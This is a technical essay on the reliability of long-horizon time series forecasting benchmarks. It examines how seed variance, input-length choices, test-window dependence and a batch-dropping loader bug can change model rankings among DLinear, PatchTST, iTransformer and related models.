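Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on these questions for *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. They compared eight models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks to search for good settings. They conclude that slight changes to the experimental setup or metrics are enough to undermine the belief that new models keep improving on old ones.

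The preprint *Position* (2025) covered the same number of datasets but five models: DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer. Half of the datasets are standard benchmarks, and the other half are larger sets such as pedestrian counts, Beijing air quality and brain recordings. For each model and dataset, Brigato and colleagues searched over input length, learning rate, depth and width. They then trained the chosen configuration with three seeds at each of the four usual horizons. They report both the mean and the best of the three scores, so readers can compare the rankings that each gives for the same runs.

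| MSE averaged over four horizons | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PedestrianCounts, mean of three | 0.2983 | **0.2915** | 0.2947 | 0.2923 | 0.3112 |
| PedestrianCounts, best of three | 0.2979 | 0.2885 | 0.2911 | **0.2859** | 0.2951 |
| BeijingAir, mean of three | 0.5829 | 0.8643 | **0.5801** | 0.5917 | 0.5818 |
| BeijingAir, best of three | 0.5823 | 0.5758 | **0.5719** | 0.5804 | 0.5765 |
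| Exchange, mean of three | 0.7754 | 0.7379 | 0.6995 | 33,705 | **0.6973** |
| Exchange, best of three | 0.7553 | 0.7169 | **0.6621** | 1.3975 | 0.6667 |

On PedestrianCounts, PatchTST leads by 0.0008 when scores are averaged over three seeds, but TimeMixer leads by 0.0026 when only the best run counts. TimeMixer gains more from taking the best run because its scores vary more across seeds. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, so dividing the gap between a model's reported mean and best score by 0.85 gives a crude estimate of its standard deviation across seeds. At a horizon of 720, this estimate is 0.016 for TimeMixer and 0.008 for PatchTST. Combining the estimates from all four horizons gives a standard error of roughly 0.003 for the difference between the two models' averages, more than three times PatchTST's lead, so three seeds are too few to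 tell which model is better.

Neither of them has the lowest MSE at any horizon of PedestrianCounts. TimeXer has the lowest at 96, 336 and 720 steps but still comes last on average, because its mean MSE at 192 steps is 0.377, while the other four models score between 0.255 and 0.266. Even TimeXer's best run at 192 steps has an MSE of 0.322, so a single unlucky seed can't be the whole explanation. A poor choice of settings is a likely cause.

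On BeijingAir, PatchTST ranks last by mean score but second by best run, and the difference comes almost entirely from the 96-step horizon. There the mean is 1.667 and the best is 0.518, while at the three longer horizons the two scores are nearly the same. For three runs to average 1.667 when the best is 0.518, at least one must have scored 2.24 or higher. If only one run failed and the other two were about equally good, the failed run scored close to 4.

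TimeMixer's failure on Exchange is far larger. At a horizon of 336, its mean MSE is 134,815 and its best is 1.58, so at least one run must have scored above 200,000. That result alone raises TimeMixer's average over all 14 datasets to 2,408, while the other four models average between 0.57 and 0.80. First place on Exchange also changes, because TimeXer leads iTransformer by 0.002 on the mean but trails it by 0.005 on the best run.

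Failed runs violate the assumptions behind the earlier calculations. With one score near 4 and two near 0.5, the scores are far from normally distributed, and the mean and standard deviation mostly reflect the failure. Reporting only the median or the best run would hide it. Someone who plans to train the model once on their own data needs to know how often training fails, and three seeds give little information about that. If one run in ten fails, all three runs will succeed 73% of the time.

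At the other extreme, DLinear's scores hardly vary between seeds. On ETTm2, its mean and best MSE differ by at most 0.0001 at every horizon, as expected for a linear model. A table of best runs therefore puts DLinear at a disadvantage, because the other models gain more from picking the best seed.

Reversals like these are uncommon in the study as a whole. Ranking models by their best run instead of their mean changes the leader on the four-horizon average for two of 13 datasets, PedestrianCounts and Exchange. It changes the leader in five of the 52 combinations of dataset and horizon. These counts exclude Electricity, because its row for horizon 192 duplicates the one for Weather. New seeds would probably change the leader more often, since the mean and the best result here come from the same three runs.

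In a smaller comparison, one model's rank fell when it was rerun with more seeds. *Monotone-Constrained Diffusion Models for Long-Horizon Production Forecasting* (2026) first ranks models by one run in each of 24 settings, then reruns the six closest models with three seeds. CSDI, which generates forecasts by gradually removing noise, scored 0.519 in the first ranking, nearly matching the 0.520 of Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained forecaster whose output doesn't depend on the seed. Over three seeds, CSDI averaged 0.604, with a spread of 0.061, and dropped to last of the six. The paper's own model, SIMS-TS, had a spread of 0.016 and kept its place.

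### Leaders that kept their place

In other benchmarks, the winners stay the same when the seeds change. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how well forecasting models perform with faulty sensors on four datasets: Beijing air quality, a wind turbine at Penmanshiel, ETTh1 and Traffic. They trained five architectures and added two fixed references, a seasonal naive forecast and the pretrained model Chronos-2. They scored each model on each dataset by its ordinary MSE, its MSE under the most damaging of eight simulated faults, and the ratio of the two, which they call degradation. Three scores on four datasets give 12 first places, and all 12 leaders kept theirs when the team repeated the training and hyperparameter search with three seeds on the same test windows.

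Changing the seed can change which model wins because the gaps between the top models are small. The next table gives the ordinary MSE of the top two models on each dataset in the main results. It omits the Beijing data, where the leading recurrent network was ahead by at least 0.013 at every seed.

| Dataset and model | Seed 42 | Seed 1001 | Seed 1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.453 | 0.444 |
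| Traffic, ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.581 | 0.575 |
| Penmanshiel, ModernTCN | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.335 |
| Penmanshiel, DLinear | 0.340 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| ETTh1, PatchTST | 0.431 | 0.435 | 0.432 |
| ETTh1, DLinear | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.438 |

On Traffic, PatchTST leads ModernTCN, a convolutional network, by more than 0.12, which is too much for a seed effect of the usual size to reverse. The gap on Penmanshiel is 0.004 to 0.007, about the same as in the example of models A and B, but both spreads there are 0.001 or less, so the gap is several times the noise. The seed did change the lower positions on Penmanshiel, where second place went to DLinear with the first seed, to the recurrent network with the second, and to DLinear and PatchTST jointly with the third.

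The 12 stable leaders are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests would be, because the three scores on each dataset are related by definition. Still, they are a reason not to assume that every published ranking is noise. Whether a lead holds depends on how large the gap between models is relative to the spread across seeds, and most of the leads in this benchmark were large.

ETTh1 is the closest case by that ratio, and it shows how little we can conclude from three seeds. PatchTST beats DLinear at every seed, by 0.008 on average. Welch's test gives t = 2.7 with only 2.8 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.08, so the lead isn't significant at the 5% level. A paired test on the same six numbers gives t = 5.2 and a p-value of 0.035. The two models' scores correlate at 0.97 across the seeds, which makes pairing look very effective. But with only three points, unrelated scores show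 a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 15% of the time. Researchers therefore need to decide before they see the scores whether to pair them, based on what the seeds control.

Pairing runs by seed can also let one bad baseline run affect every comparison made with it. Windmann and colleagues compare each method for improving robustness with a baseline trained from the same seed. On the Beijing data, the PatchTST baseline's ordinary MSE stayed between 0.330 and 0.338 across three seeds, but its degradation was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. Training on simulated faults appeared to lower degradation by 1.0 at the second seed, mainly because the baseline was so bad, but raised it by 0.16 at the third.

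### What more seeds cannot measure

All of these runs use the same test data. With enough seeds, a researcher can measure A's lead over B on the four test months of ETTh1 to any desired precision, but this doesn't show whether A would also win in the next four months. Suppose A's true lead varies from one period to another, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.010. B would then win in 34% of periods, even if the researcher averaged a thousand seeds in each.

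The Penmanshiel results contain both kinds of uncertainty. ModernTCN beat DLinear with all three seeds. But Windmann and colleagues also calculated how much the scores depend on which test windows are included, and the 95% intervals are 0.324 to 0.346 for ModernTCN and 0.329 to 0.351 for DLinear. They overlap almost completely. Separate intervals are not the best way to compare two models, because both face the same windows and tend to find the same ones difficult. The relevant quantity is the difference at each window t,

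d(t) = error of B on window t − error of A on window t

whose average over the test set is the gap between the two scores. Unlike pairing by seed, pairing by window nearly always reduces the noise.

The bootstrap is the standard tool for measuring uncertainty in an average like this. It draws N windows at random from the N available, with replacement, computes the average of d(t), repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The ordinary version assumes the windows are independent, but consecutive ones share L + H − 1 of their L + H steps, as *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* points out, so their errors are almost the same.

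A rough model shows how much this matters. Suppose the errors at different time steps are independent, and the error of a window is their average over H steps. Two windows that start k steps apart share H − k target steps, so their errors have a correlation of 1 − k/H. Compared with independent windows, the variance of the overall average is larger by a factor of

1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/H) = H

where the sum runs from k = 1 to H − 1. At a horizon of 96, the 2,785 test windows of ETTh1 are therefore worth about 29 independent ones, and an ordinary bootstrap gives an interval about ten times too narrow. At a horizon of 720, the 2,161 windows are worth three. In real series the errors also persist from one day to the next, so even these numbers are optimistic.

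A block bootstrap handles the overlap by resampling blocks of consecutive windows. For a horizon of 96, each block might contain 192 windows. Each repetition picks 15 starting points at random, joins the 15 blocks, cuts the result to 2,785 windows and averages d(t). Because neighbouring windows stay together within a block, the spread of the resampled averages roughly reflects the dependence between windows. The blocks need to be at least as long as the horizon, and longer if errors persist, but there must also be enough of them. With a horizon of 720, ETTh1 has only three full blocks, too few for a meaningful interval. To include seed noise, each repetition can also draw a random set of runs for each model before computing the differences.

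Even a well-chosen block bootstrap only resamples the months in the test set. The same limit applies to benchmarks that generate fresh test data from existing series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) redraws the artificial changes to its test series with ten seeds while keeping the pretrained models fixed. The rankings hardly move, with an average rank correlation between draws of 0.987 on the short-horizon tasks and 1.000 on one of the medium-horizon scores. But the underlying series are the same each time, so this stability doesn't show whether the rankings would hold in a later year.

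A direct check requires data from another period, which the ETT datasets already include. The standard split uses only the first 20 months, or 14,400 of the 17,420 hourly steps. The remaining 3,020 steps cover about four more months, enough for 2,925 more test windows at a horizon of 96.

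## Input length and the order of models

Changing the input length often changes a model's score by much more than the variation between repeated runs with different seeds, and the size of the change differs between models. On Traffic, one small model's MSE falls by more than a third when its input grows from 96 to 720 steps. The winner of a benchmark can therefore depend on whether every model gets 96 steps or each gets the length that works best for it.

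### What a longer input adds

Suppose a series repeats the same irregular pattern every 100 steps, without noise. A linear model with an input of at least 100 steps can forecast it exactly by putting a weight of 1 on the value one period before each target and 0 on everything else. With an input of only 60 steps, in general no single set of weights works at all 100 positions in the cycle.

A pure sine wave with a period of 100 steps is a special case. Copying from 100 steps back works here too, but two clean values are already enough, because

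x(t+1) = 2 cos(2π/100) · x(t) − x(t−1)

Real measurements contain noise, though, and forecasts from very short inputs amplify it. To forecast 25 steps ahead from two values, the model needs weights of about 15.9 and −15.9, so the forecast error is 22.5 times as large as the noise in each measurement. A least-squares fit of the sine wave to a full period of 100 values reduces the error to 0.14 times the noise.

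The same thing happens in less regular systems. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2025), in *LETS Forecast*, simulated the Lorenz system, a set of three linked equations with chaotic behaviour, and observed only one of its three variables. They searched for the past moment whose recent values were most like the present ones, then checked whether the full system had also been in its most similar state then. Without noise, comparing a single value found the right moment 71% of the time, and comparing ten values found it 99.8% of the time. With noise, the figures were 8% and 40%.

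In hourly data on human activity, the important periods are usually 24 steps (a day) and 168 steps (a week). An input of 96 steps covers four days. If it ends on Thursday night, it contains only Monday to Thursday, so a channel-independent model has to forecast the weekend without any data from the previous one.

A longer input can also give a better estimate of the current level of the series, but only up to a point. Many models subtract the mean of the input before forecasting and add it back afterwards. Suppose each measurement has noise with variance r, and the level itself takes a random step with variance q at every time step. The mean of the last L values then misses the current level with a variance of about

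r/L + qL/3

As L increases, the noise term shrinks and the drift term grows. With r = 1 and q = 0.0001, the variance is 0.014 at 96 steps, falls to a minimum of 0.012 at about 173, and rises to 0.025 at 720. The best length is shorter when the level moves faster.

### What a longer input costs

A linear model with 720 input steps can do anything that one with 96 steps can do, since it can set the other 624 weights to zero. With unlimited training data from an unchanging process, its error would never rise with the input length L. When the error rises, it is because the model has to learn those weights from limited data or because the series has changed since the training period.

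DLinear's two layers have 2H(L + 1) parameters in total, where H is the horizon and L is the input length. At a horizon of 720, that is 139,680 parameters for an input of 96 steps and 1,038,240 for an input of 720 steps.

Longer windows also leave fewer separate training examples. The 8,640 training hours of ETTh1 hold 45 non-overlapping windows when the input length L and the horizon H are both 96, but only 6 when both are 720. If only the input grows to 720, they hold 10. The usual count, which includes overlapping windows, understates this loss because it falls only from 8,449 to 7,201 when both lengths grow from 96 to 720.

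Training on less data can lower a model's error. When Zeng and colleagues trained FEDformer on one year of Traffic instead of the full training set of about 17 months, its MSE fell by roughly 3% at all four horizons. They suggest that a whole year contains clearer patterns than a longer but incomplete period. The effect of losing windows is therefore worth measuring on each dataset.

Long inputs also cause practical problems that benchmark scores don't measure. A new hourly sensor has to run for 30 days before a model with 720 input steps can make its first forecast from real data, compared with four days for a model with 96. A faulty reading also stays in the longer input for 30 days.

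### Error curves for single models

*SparseTSF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests a very small channel-independent model at four input lengths. The model splits an hourly series into 24 shorter ones, one for each hour of the day, and forecasts all of them with the same linear layer. It has only 925 parameters when L and H are both 720. The table gives its MSE averaged over the four usual horizons.

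| Input length | Days covered | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4 | 0.428 | 0.356 | 0.222 | 0.635 |
| 192 | 8 | 0.413 | 0.339 | 0.183 | 0.467 |
| 336 | 14 | 0.404 | 0.320 | 0.171 | 0.429 |
| 720 | 30 | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.163 | 0.405 |

The average falls with each increase in input length on all four datasets. From the shortest input to the longest, it drops by 36% on Traffic but only 8% on ETTh1. Almost three quarters of the improvement on Traffic comes between 96 and 192 steps, and 192 is the shortest of these lengths that covers a whole week. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to their cycles, since Traffic has a strong weekly cycle while ETTh1 mainly has a daily one, which 96 steps already cover.

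Results for individual datasets and horizons are less regular than the averages. On ETTh1 at a horizon of 336, the MSE falls from 0.447 to 0.390 as the input grows to 336 steps, then rises to 0.405 at 720. At a horizon of 96, it rises from 0.371 to 0.393 between 192 and 336 input steps, then drops to 0.354. With 720 input steps, Lin and colleagues report a seed spread of 0.001 at the 336 horizon and 0.006 at the 96 horizon. If the spread is similar at shorter input lengths, seed noise is unlikely to explain these changes.

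Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TA-SparseMG*, found much the same pattern with a larger model based on SparseTSF. Averaged over six datasets and four horizons, the model's MSE fell 19%, from 0.354 with 96 input steps to 0.287 with 720, and it decreased on most datasets and horizons. They changed only the input length. This isolates the effect of input length but may exaggerate it, because their main experiments use 720 steps, and a learning rate or network that works well at that length may be a poor choice for 96.

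Longer inputs do not help every architecture. Zeng and colleagues varied the input from 24 to 720 steps on the Electricity dataset, with a forecast horizon of 720 steps. As the input grew, the errors of their linear models fell substantially, while those of the Transformers available at the time stayed level or rose. They attribute this to the Transformers overfitting the noise in longer inputs.

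Majeedi and colleagues compared their model, DeepEDM, with other models on Traffic. DeepEDM forecasts from past moments that resemble the present one. The input was always twice as long as the horizon, so every model got the same input length at a given horizon, but that length grew with the horizon.

| MSE on Traffic | H = 48, L = 96 | H = 144, L = 288 | H = 192, L = 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEDM | 0.448 | 0.380 | 0.387 |
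| PatchTST | 0.426 | 0.405 | 0.404 |
| DLinear | 0.488 | 0.452 | 0.438 |
| iTransformer | 0.369 | 0.373 | 0.374 |

Three of these models have a lower error when forecasting eight days ahead than two, even though the longer horizon should be harder, probably because the input for their two-day forecasts covers less than a full week. iTransformer's error barely changes, perhaps because it can make up for a short history by using data from the other 861 sensors. Its lead over DeepEDM is 0.079 with 96 input steps and 0.007 with 288, so the first column alone would give a very different impression of the two models.

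### How 96 steps became the standard

When Zeng and colleagues published DLinear, models still used different input lengths. They concluded that 96 steps suited most of the Transformers they tested, and gave their own linear models 336. In 2023 the paper introducing TimesNet, a convolutional network, set the input to 96 steps for every model to make the comparison fairer, as Brigato and colleagues recount. Abdelmalak and colleagues credit iTransformer with popularizing this choice. A length that suited the Transformers of 2021 and 2022 became the default for models that work quite differently.

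Short inputs most clearly hurt DLinear, whose developers had warned that it underfits with fewer than 336 steps. On Weather, where measurements are ten minutes apart, 96 steps cover only 16 hours, less than one daily cycle. Brigato and colleagues collected DLinear's published MSEs on this dataset at a horizon of 96 and also ran the model. With settings shared by all models, earlier papers report 0.195 or 0.196, and Brigato and colleagues got 0.198. With settings tuned for DLinear, the earlier figure is 0.176 and theirs is 0.168, which is 15% lower than their result with shared settings.

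Their search also changed the learning rate, so L may not explain all of the improvement. But DLinear has no width or depth to tune, which leaves few other explanations. Liu and colleagues, at another laboratory, got a consistent result of 0.169 when they ran DLinear with 720 steps. The difference of 0.02 to 0.03 is also far larger than the spread of about 0.001 between seeds in most experiments on Weather.

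The order of models can change too. TSLib, a widely used code library and benchmark, has published average MSEs both with shared settings and with settings searched separately for each model. Brigato and colleagues list the same three models as the top three in both cases.

| Average MSE in TSLib | Shared settings | Separate search |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.342 | 0.317 |
| N-BEATS | 0.371 | 0.313 |
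| PatchTST | 0.373 | 0.305 |

PatchTST moves from third place to first, because its error falls by 18% and iTransformer's by only 7%. As Brigato and colleagues point out, TSLib's developers don't describe the search or the input lengths, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from input length and how much from other settings.

### Six models, each with its own length

Abdelmalak and colleagues ran the most direct test of how tuning the input length affects the order of models. They used DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, Crossformer, TimeMixer and the feedforward network TSMixer. They built both a channel-independent and a channel-dependent variant of four of these, which gave ten variants in total. For example, they removed the attention across series from Crossformer and let PatchTST attend to the patches of all series at once.

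For each variant, dataset and horizon, they ran 20 search trials with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to pick promising settings. The search covered the input length (96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps), learning rate, width, depth and dropout. They kept the configuration with the lowest validation error and trained it with five seeds.

The comparison covers ten variants on seven standard datasets and six simulated chaotic systems (such as a double pendulum) whose equations link each variable to the others. The table shows each variant's average rank, where 1 is best.

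| Variant | Standard datasets | Chaotic systems |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, channel-independent | 2.14 | 5.17 |
| PatchTST, channel-dependent | 5.43 | 5.67 |
| TSMixer, channel-independent | 2.71 | 8.83 |
| TSMixer, channel-dependent | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| Crossformer, channel-independent | 7.29 | 2.50 |
| Crossformer, channel-dependent | 8.14 | 1.50 |
| TimeMixer, channel-independent | 5.29 | 5.50 |
| TimeMixer, channel-dependent | 6.57 | 3.30 |
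| DLinear | 5.43 | 9.83 |
| iTransformer | 5.86 | 5.17 |

The original channel-independent PatchTST ranks first on the standard datasets. Abdelmalak and colleagues compared the channel-independent and channel-dependent variants of each model on each dataset. The channel-independent variant won 21 comparisons and lost 7 on the standard datasets, but won 6 and lost 18 on the chaotic systems.

Other architectural choices matter too, besides whether a model is channel-independent or channel-dependent. On the chaotic systems, Crossformer without attention across series still ranks ahead of the channel-dependent variants of every other model, so much of its performance must come from the rest of its architecture.

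#### Which lengths the search chose

The channel-independent models ended up with an input length of 96 steps in only 11% of cases. The channel-dependent models used 96 or 192 steps in 55%. If all five lengths were equally good, these shares would be about 20% and 40%. DLinear consistently did best with 336 or 720 steps.

The best input length also depends on the dataset. Inputs shorter than 336 steps worked better on ETTh2, while inputs of 336 or more often worked better on ETTm2, which has four measurements an hour. At a horizon of 720, longer inputs were more often the better choice on all datasets.

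One explanation is that a series' own history can partly replace the information in the other series. Takens' theorem, which Majeedi and colleagues use as the basis for DeepEDM, describes an idealised case. If a noise-free system has a state with d dimensions, 2d + 1 successive values of one variable are generally enough to determine that state (seven values for three dimensions). A model that sees enough of one variable's past could then do without the others. In practice, noise and limited training data make this replacement incomplete.

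Abdelmalak and colleagues looked for the same effect with Granger causality tests, which compare a linear forecast from a series' own past with one that also uses the past of a second series. The F-statistic is the reduction in squared error per added coefficient, relative to the error that remains. A value near 1 means the second series adds nothing useful. On the standard datasets, the average F was 2.46 with 30 past steps, 1.40 with 96 and 1.23 with 192. On the chaotic systems, it was 335, 88.5 and 35.3 for the same input lengths.

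The decline with length fits the substitution argument, but some of it arises because F measures the gain per coefficient. If most of the useful information is in the latest few steps, a longer input mainly adds useless coefficients, and the gain per coefficient falls. Two of the six chaotic systems, both variants of the Lorenz system, also dominate the averages for that group. Another, a Hopfield neural network, has an F of only 2.86 with 30 past steps, below the 4.71 for Traffic. Yet TimeMixer's MSE on the Hopfield system is 0.245 with channel mixing and 0.622 without. A low score in this linear test is therefore weak evidence that a nonlinear model can ignore the other series.

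Two channel-dependent models can also need different input lengths. Abdelmalak and colleagues compared Crossformer and TimeMixer on the Weather dataset at a horizon of 96 steps, tuning all other settings separately at each input length. Crossformer was clearly better than TimeMixer with 96 input steps but worse with 336.

#### How far the results can be trusted

The finding that channel-independent variants do better on the standard datasets looks reliable. A recount of the comparisons from the published averages favors them 22 to 6, instead of 21 to 7. Excluding three comparisons on Traffic in which one of the two variants ran out of memory, the count is 21 to 4.

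PatchTST's first place is less secure. It scores best on three datasets, but its values for Electricity and Traffic come from the TimeMixer paper, not from new runs. The Traffic values are identical to those listed for TimeMixer at all four horizons and differ at three of them from the PatchTST scores that Lin and colleagues reproduce, so someone may have copied the wrong column. On ETTh1, where the team trained PatchTST itself, PatchTST's error is 0.422 and DLinear's is 0.423, a difference well within seed noise. DLinear has the lowest error of all ten variants at three of the four horizons.

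One of DLinear's own scores looks wrong too. Its MSE on Weather at a horizon of 96 is 0.374, more than double the 0.168 to 0.176 that others get after tuning. A value of 0.17 would lower its average on Weather from 0.289 to 0.238 and move DLinear from ninth place to fourth on that dataset.

It also seems that the search wasn't always separate for each variant. In one of the published lists of best settings, both PatchTST variants have the same learning rate to three digits, the same dropout and the same input length of 192, which would be very unlikely if the searches were independent.

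The study's main limitation is that its search changed the learning rate and network size along with L, so the final scores don't show how much the input length contributed. The study also doesn't report results for the same models and search with L fixed at 96 steps. Its direct evidence that length alone can reverse the order of models is the Weather curve. For the other datasets, the argument depends on comparing its ranks with those in papers that used different settings.

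Brigato and colleagues also tuned the input length for each model. Across their 14 datasets, PatchTST had a lower error than iTransformer on eight and a higher one on six. They also checked whether iTransformer did better where the series were more alike, using principal component analysis to measure the similarity, and found no such pattern. Together, the two studies suggest that PatchTST is at least competitive with a suitable input length, but they don't establish that it is the best model in general.

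### The same length for all, or the best length for each

The argument for comparing models at a fixed input length is that every model should have the same information and use roughly the same amount of compute. If one model gets four days of data and another gets thirty, a difference in error may have nothing to do with the architecture. A fixed length also leaves one fewer setting to tune, and it suits users who have only a short history.

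Models with the same input length may still use different amounts of information. With 96 steps on Traffic, PatchTST forecasts each series from 96 values, while iTransformer can draw on 82,752 (96 from each of the 862 series). This difference helps explain why a short fixed length tends to favour channel-dependent models.

Giving every model the same input length doesn't equalise training time or memory use. Liu and colleagues trained several models on Traffic with an input length and forecast horizon of 720 and a batch size of 4. PatchTST needed 662 seconds per epoch and 16.1 GB of memory, iTransformer 114 seconds and 1.1 GB, and DLinear 42 seconds and 0.15 GB. If the aim is to equalise time or memory, it would make more sense to set a limit on it and let each model use as long an input as the limit allows.

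A longer standard input length would not solve the problem either, because it would put other models at a disadvantage. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, where every model gets 720 input steps, iTransformer has an MSE of 0.700 on ETTh1 at a horizon of 720, against 0.499 for DLinear. When Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned iTransformer's input length and other settings, its MSE was 0.541 for the same dataset and horizon.

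Results on Weather from two laboratories are consistent with DLinear gaining more than iTransformer from a long input. With 96 input steps and a horizon of 48, Majeedi and colleagues report a lower error for iTransformer (0.137) than for DLinear (0.156). With 720 input steps and a horizon of 96, Liu and colleagues report a lower error for DLinear (0.169) than for iTransformer (0.180). The horizons also differ, so this isn't a clean test of input length.

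The argument for tuning each model's input length before comparing scores is that people use forecasting models this way. Someone with three years of hourly data has no reason to give a model only the last four days, or 96 steps. If DLinear works best with 336 steps, its score at 96 is little help in deciding whether to use it.

Tuning has its own weaknesses. The result depends on how thoroughly each model was searched, and a single tuned score can hide that the winner needs a month of clean data before every forecast. The worst case is tuning the input length for only some of the models. Abdelmalak and colleagues report that IRPA's developers tried inputs of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for their own model but left all its competitors at 96. Such a comparison lacks both the equal inputs of a fixed length and the realism of tuning every model.

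A table of results at 96 input steps can show which model does best when only 96 steps are available. It can't support a claim that one architecture forecasts better than another in general, because a user with more data could give the losing model a longer input. A comparison that tunes the input length for each model is better evidence for that broader claim, provided that all models get a similar search and the length is chosen on validation data.

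Some researchers now publish results both with shared settings and after a search. TSLib has a set of averages for each. TimeMixer reports shared settings in its main results and a search for every model in an appendix. According to Brigato and colleagues, TimeMixer has the lowest MSE in 93.8% of cells with shared settings and 81.2% after the search. Where it doesn't, it usually loses to PatchTST. Majeedi and colleagues use an input twice as long as the horizon in their main table and add a search over input lengths in an appendix. The benchmark BasicTS+ tries four input lengths from 96 to 720 at a horizon of 336 and reports the best result for each model.

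### Scoring every length on the same targets

A sweep over input lengths is valid only if it tests every length on the same forecast targets. The usual code ensures this by letting the input extend back into the validation months. If the code instead requires both the input and the targets to lie inside the test set, longer inputs exclude more of the earliest targets.

Under that stricter rule, the 2,880 test hours of ETTh1 give 2,689 windows at a horizon of 96 with 96 input steps, but only 2,065 with 720. The longer input leaves out the targets of the first 624 windows, which start during the first 26 days. If those windows had an MSE of 0.60 and the rest had 0.36, a model that made the same forecasts at both lengths would score 0.416 with the short input and 0.360 with the long one, a spurious improvement of 13%.

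The validation set needs the same treatment, since its scores decide which length to keep. Training windows are harder to equalise because a longer input uses up more of the start of the series, leaving fewer targets to learn from. Researchers can start all training targets where the longest input first fits, to isolate the effect of the extra history, or let each length use every available window, to find out what works best in practice.

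The bug that drops the last incomplete batch of test windows can also distort a comparison of input lengths. Lin and colleagues credit the developers of TFB, a large forecasting benchmark, and FITS, a small model that works with frequencies, with discovering the bug. If the batch size stays the same, every input length loses the same windows, so the comparison is at least consistent. But longer inputs need more memory, so researchers often reduce the batch size, and each length then loses a different part of the test set.

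The dropped windows can change the measured error a lot. Lin and colleagues used a batch size of 256 on ETTh2, which has the same test length as ETTh1. At a horizon of 336, this drops 241 of 2,545 windows. SparseTSF's MSE was 0.312 with the bug and 0.359 after the correction. If the forecasts themselves didn't change, the dropped windows must have had an average MSE of about 0.81.

On ETTh2, SparseTSF had the lowest MSE at all four horizons in the original table, but FITS had the lowest at all four in the corrected one. Lin and colleagues also reran FITS for the new table, so the bug may not explain the whole reversal.

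With the same numbers, suppose a researcher sweeps over input lengths, using a batch size of 256 for short inputs and 32 for long ones. The smaller batches drop only 17 windows, so the long-input test includes 224 of the difficult windows that the short-input test omits. Even if the forecasts were identical, the MSE would be 0.312 for the short input and about 0.356 for the long one, and the longer input would appear to make the model 14% worse.

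## Model size and its interaction with input length

In most forecasting models, a longer input also adds weights to the network. A plot of error against input length therefore mixes the effect of more history with the effect of a larger model.

### How parameter counts grow with the input

At a horizon of 96, DLinear's 2(LH + H) parameters come to 18,624 with 96 input steps and 138,432 with 720.

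PatchTST's Transformer layers keep almost the same number of weights at any input length, but its output layer grows. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SACQ*, describe this common design as a flatten readout. It joins the encoded patches into one long vector and maps that vector to the whole horizon with a single dense layer. With P patches of width D, the layer has P · D · H weights and H constants. PatchTST starts a new patch every 8 steps and pads the end of the input, so P is L/8 at the usual lengths. (PatchTST/42 and PatchTST/64 are named after their patch counts at 336 and 512 steps.) The output layer therefore has

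(L/8) · D · H + H

parameters. At a width of 16, which Nie and colleagues used on ETTh1 and ETTh2, this comes to 2LH + H, almost exactly the size of DLinear. The next table gives counts for a horizon of 96.

| Part of the model | L = 96 | L = 336 | L = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, whole model | 18,624 | 64,704 | 138,432 |
| PatchTST output layer, width 16 | 18,528 | 64,608 | 138,336 |
| PatchTST output layer, width 128 | 147,552 | 516,192 | 1,106,016 |
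| iTransformer input layer, width 512 | 49,664 | 172,544 | 369,152 |
| FITS, whole model | 840 | 2,091 | 5,913 |
| SparseTSF, whole model | 41 | 81 | 145 |

PatchTST's output layer can have more parameters than the rest of the model. Lin and colleagues report a total of 6.31 million parameters for PatchTST on Electricity at a horizon of 720. An input of 512 steps and a model width of 128 would give that total, with 5.90 million parameters (93%) in the output layer.

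iTransformer behaves differently. Only its input layer depends on L, and four Transformer blocks of width 512, with feedforward layers of the same width, have about 6.3 million weights. Going from 96 to 720 input steps adds 5% to that. The same sweep makes DLinear 7.4 times as large, so the two models' length curves don't measure the same thing.

### The same history with fewer weights

One way to separate the two effects is to keep the input length fixed and reduce the number of weights. SparseTSF does this by sharing weights across the hours of the day. With a period of w steps, it has

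⌊L/w⌋ · ⌊H/w⌋ + 2⌊w/2⌋ + 1

parameters, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. When it appeared in 2024, its developers presented it as the first long-horizon forecaster with fewer than 1,000 parameters. Lin and colleagues compared it with an ordinary linear layer at the same input length and with the same normalisation. The table assumes their default of 720 input steps for the parameter counts.

| Horizon | Parameters, linear | Parameters, SparseTSF | ETTh1 MSE, linear | ETTh1 MSE, SparseTSF | ETTh2 MSE, linear | ETTh2 MSE, SparseTSF |
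|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 69,216 | 145 | 0.371 | 0.359 | 0.257 | 0.267 |
| 192 | 138,432 | 265 | 0.460 | 0.397 | 0.337 | 0.314 |
| 336 | 242,256 | 445 | 0.417 | 0.404 | 0.336 | 0.312 |
| 720 | 519,120 | 925 | 0.424 | 0.417 | 0.391 | 0.370 |

SparseTSF has lower error than the linear layer in seven of eight cells, with less than 1% of the weights. These datasets evidently don't need a separate weight for every pair of input and forecast steps. However, the linear layer's 0.460 on ETTh1 is worse than its scores at the two longer horizons, which suggests a bad run or poor settings. The SparseTSF scores on ETTh2 also predate the fix for the test-loader bug.

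Changing the period w gives a rough comparison of model sizes at a fixed input length. On ETTh1 at a horizon of 720, periods of 48, 24, 12 and 6 steps give models with 274, 925, 3,613 and 14,407 parameters. Their MSEs are 0.427, 0.417, 0.423 and 0.427, so the error falls and then rises as the model grows. But the lowest error occurs where w matches the data's daily cycle of 24 steps, and that match could explain the result without any effect of size.

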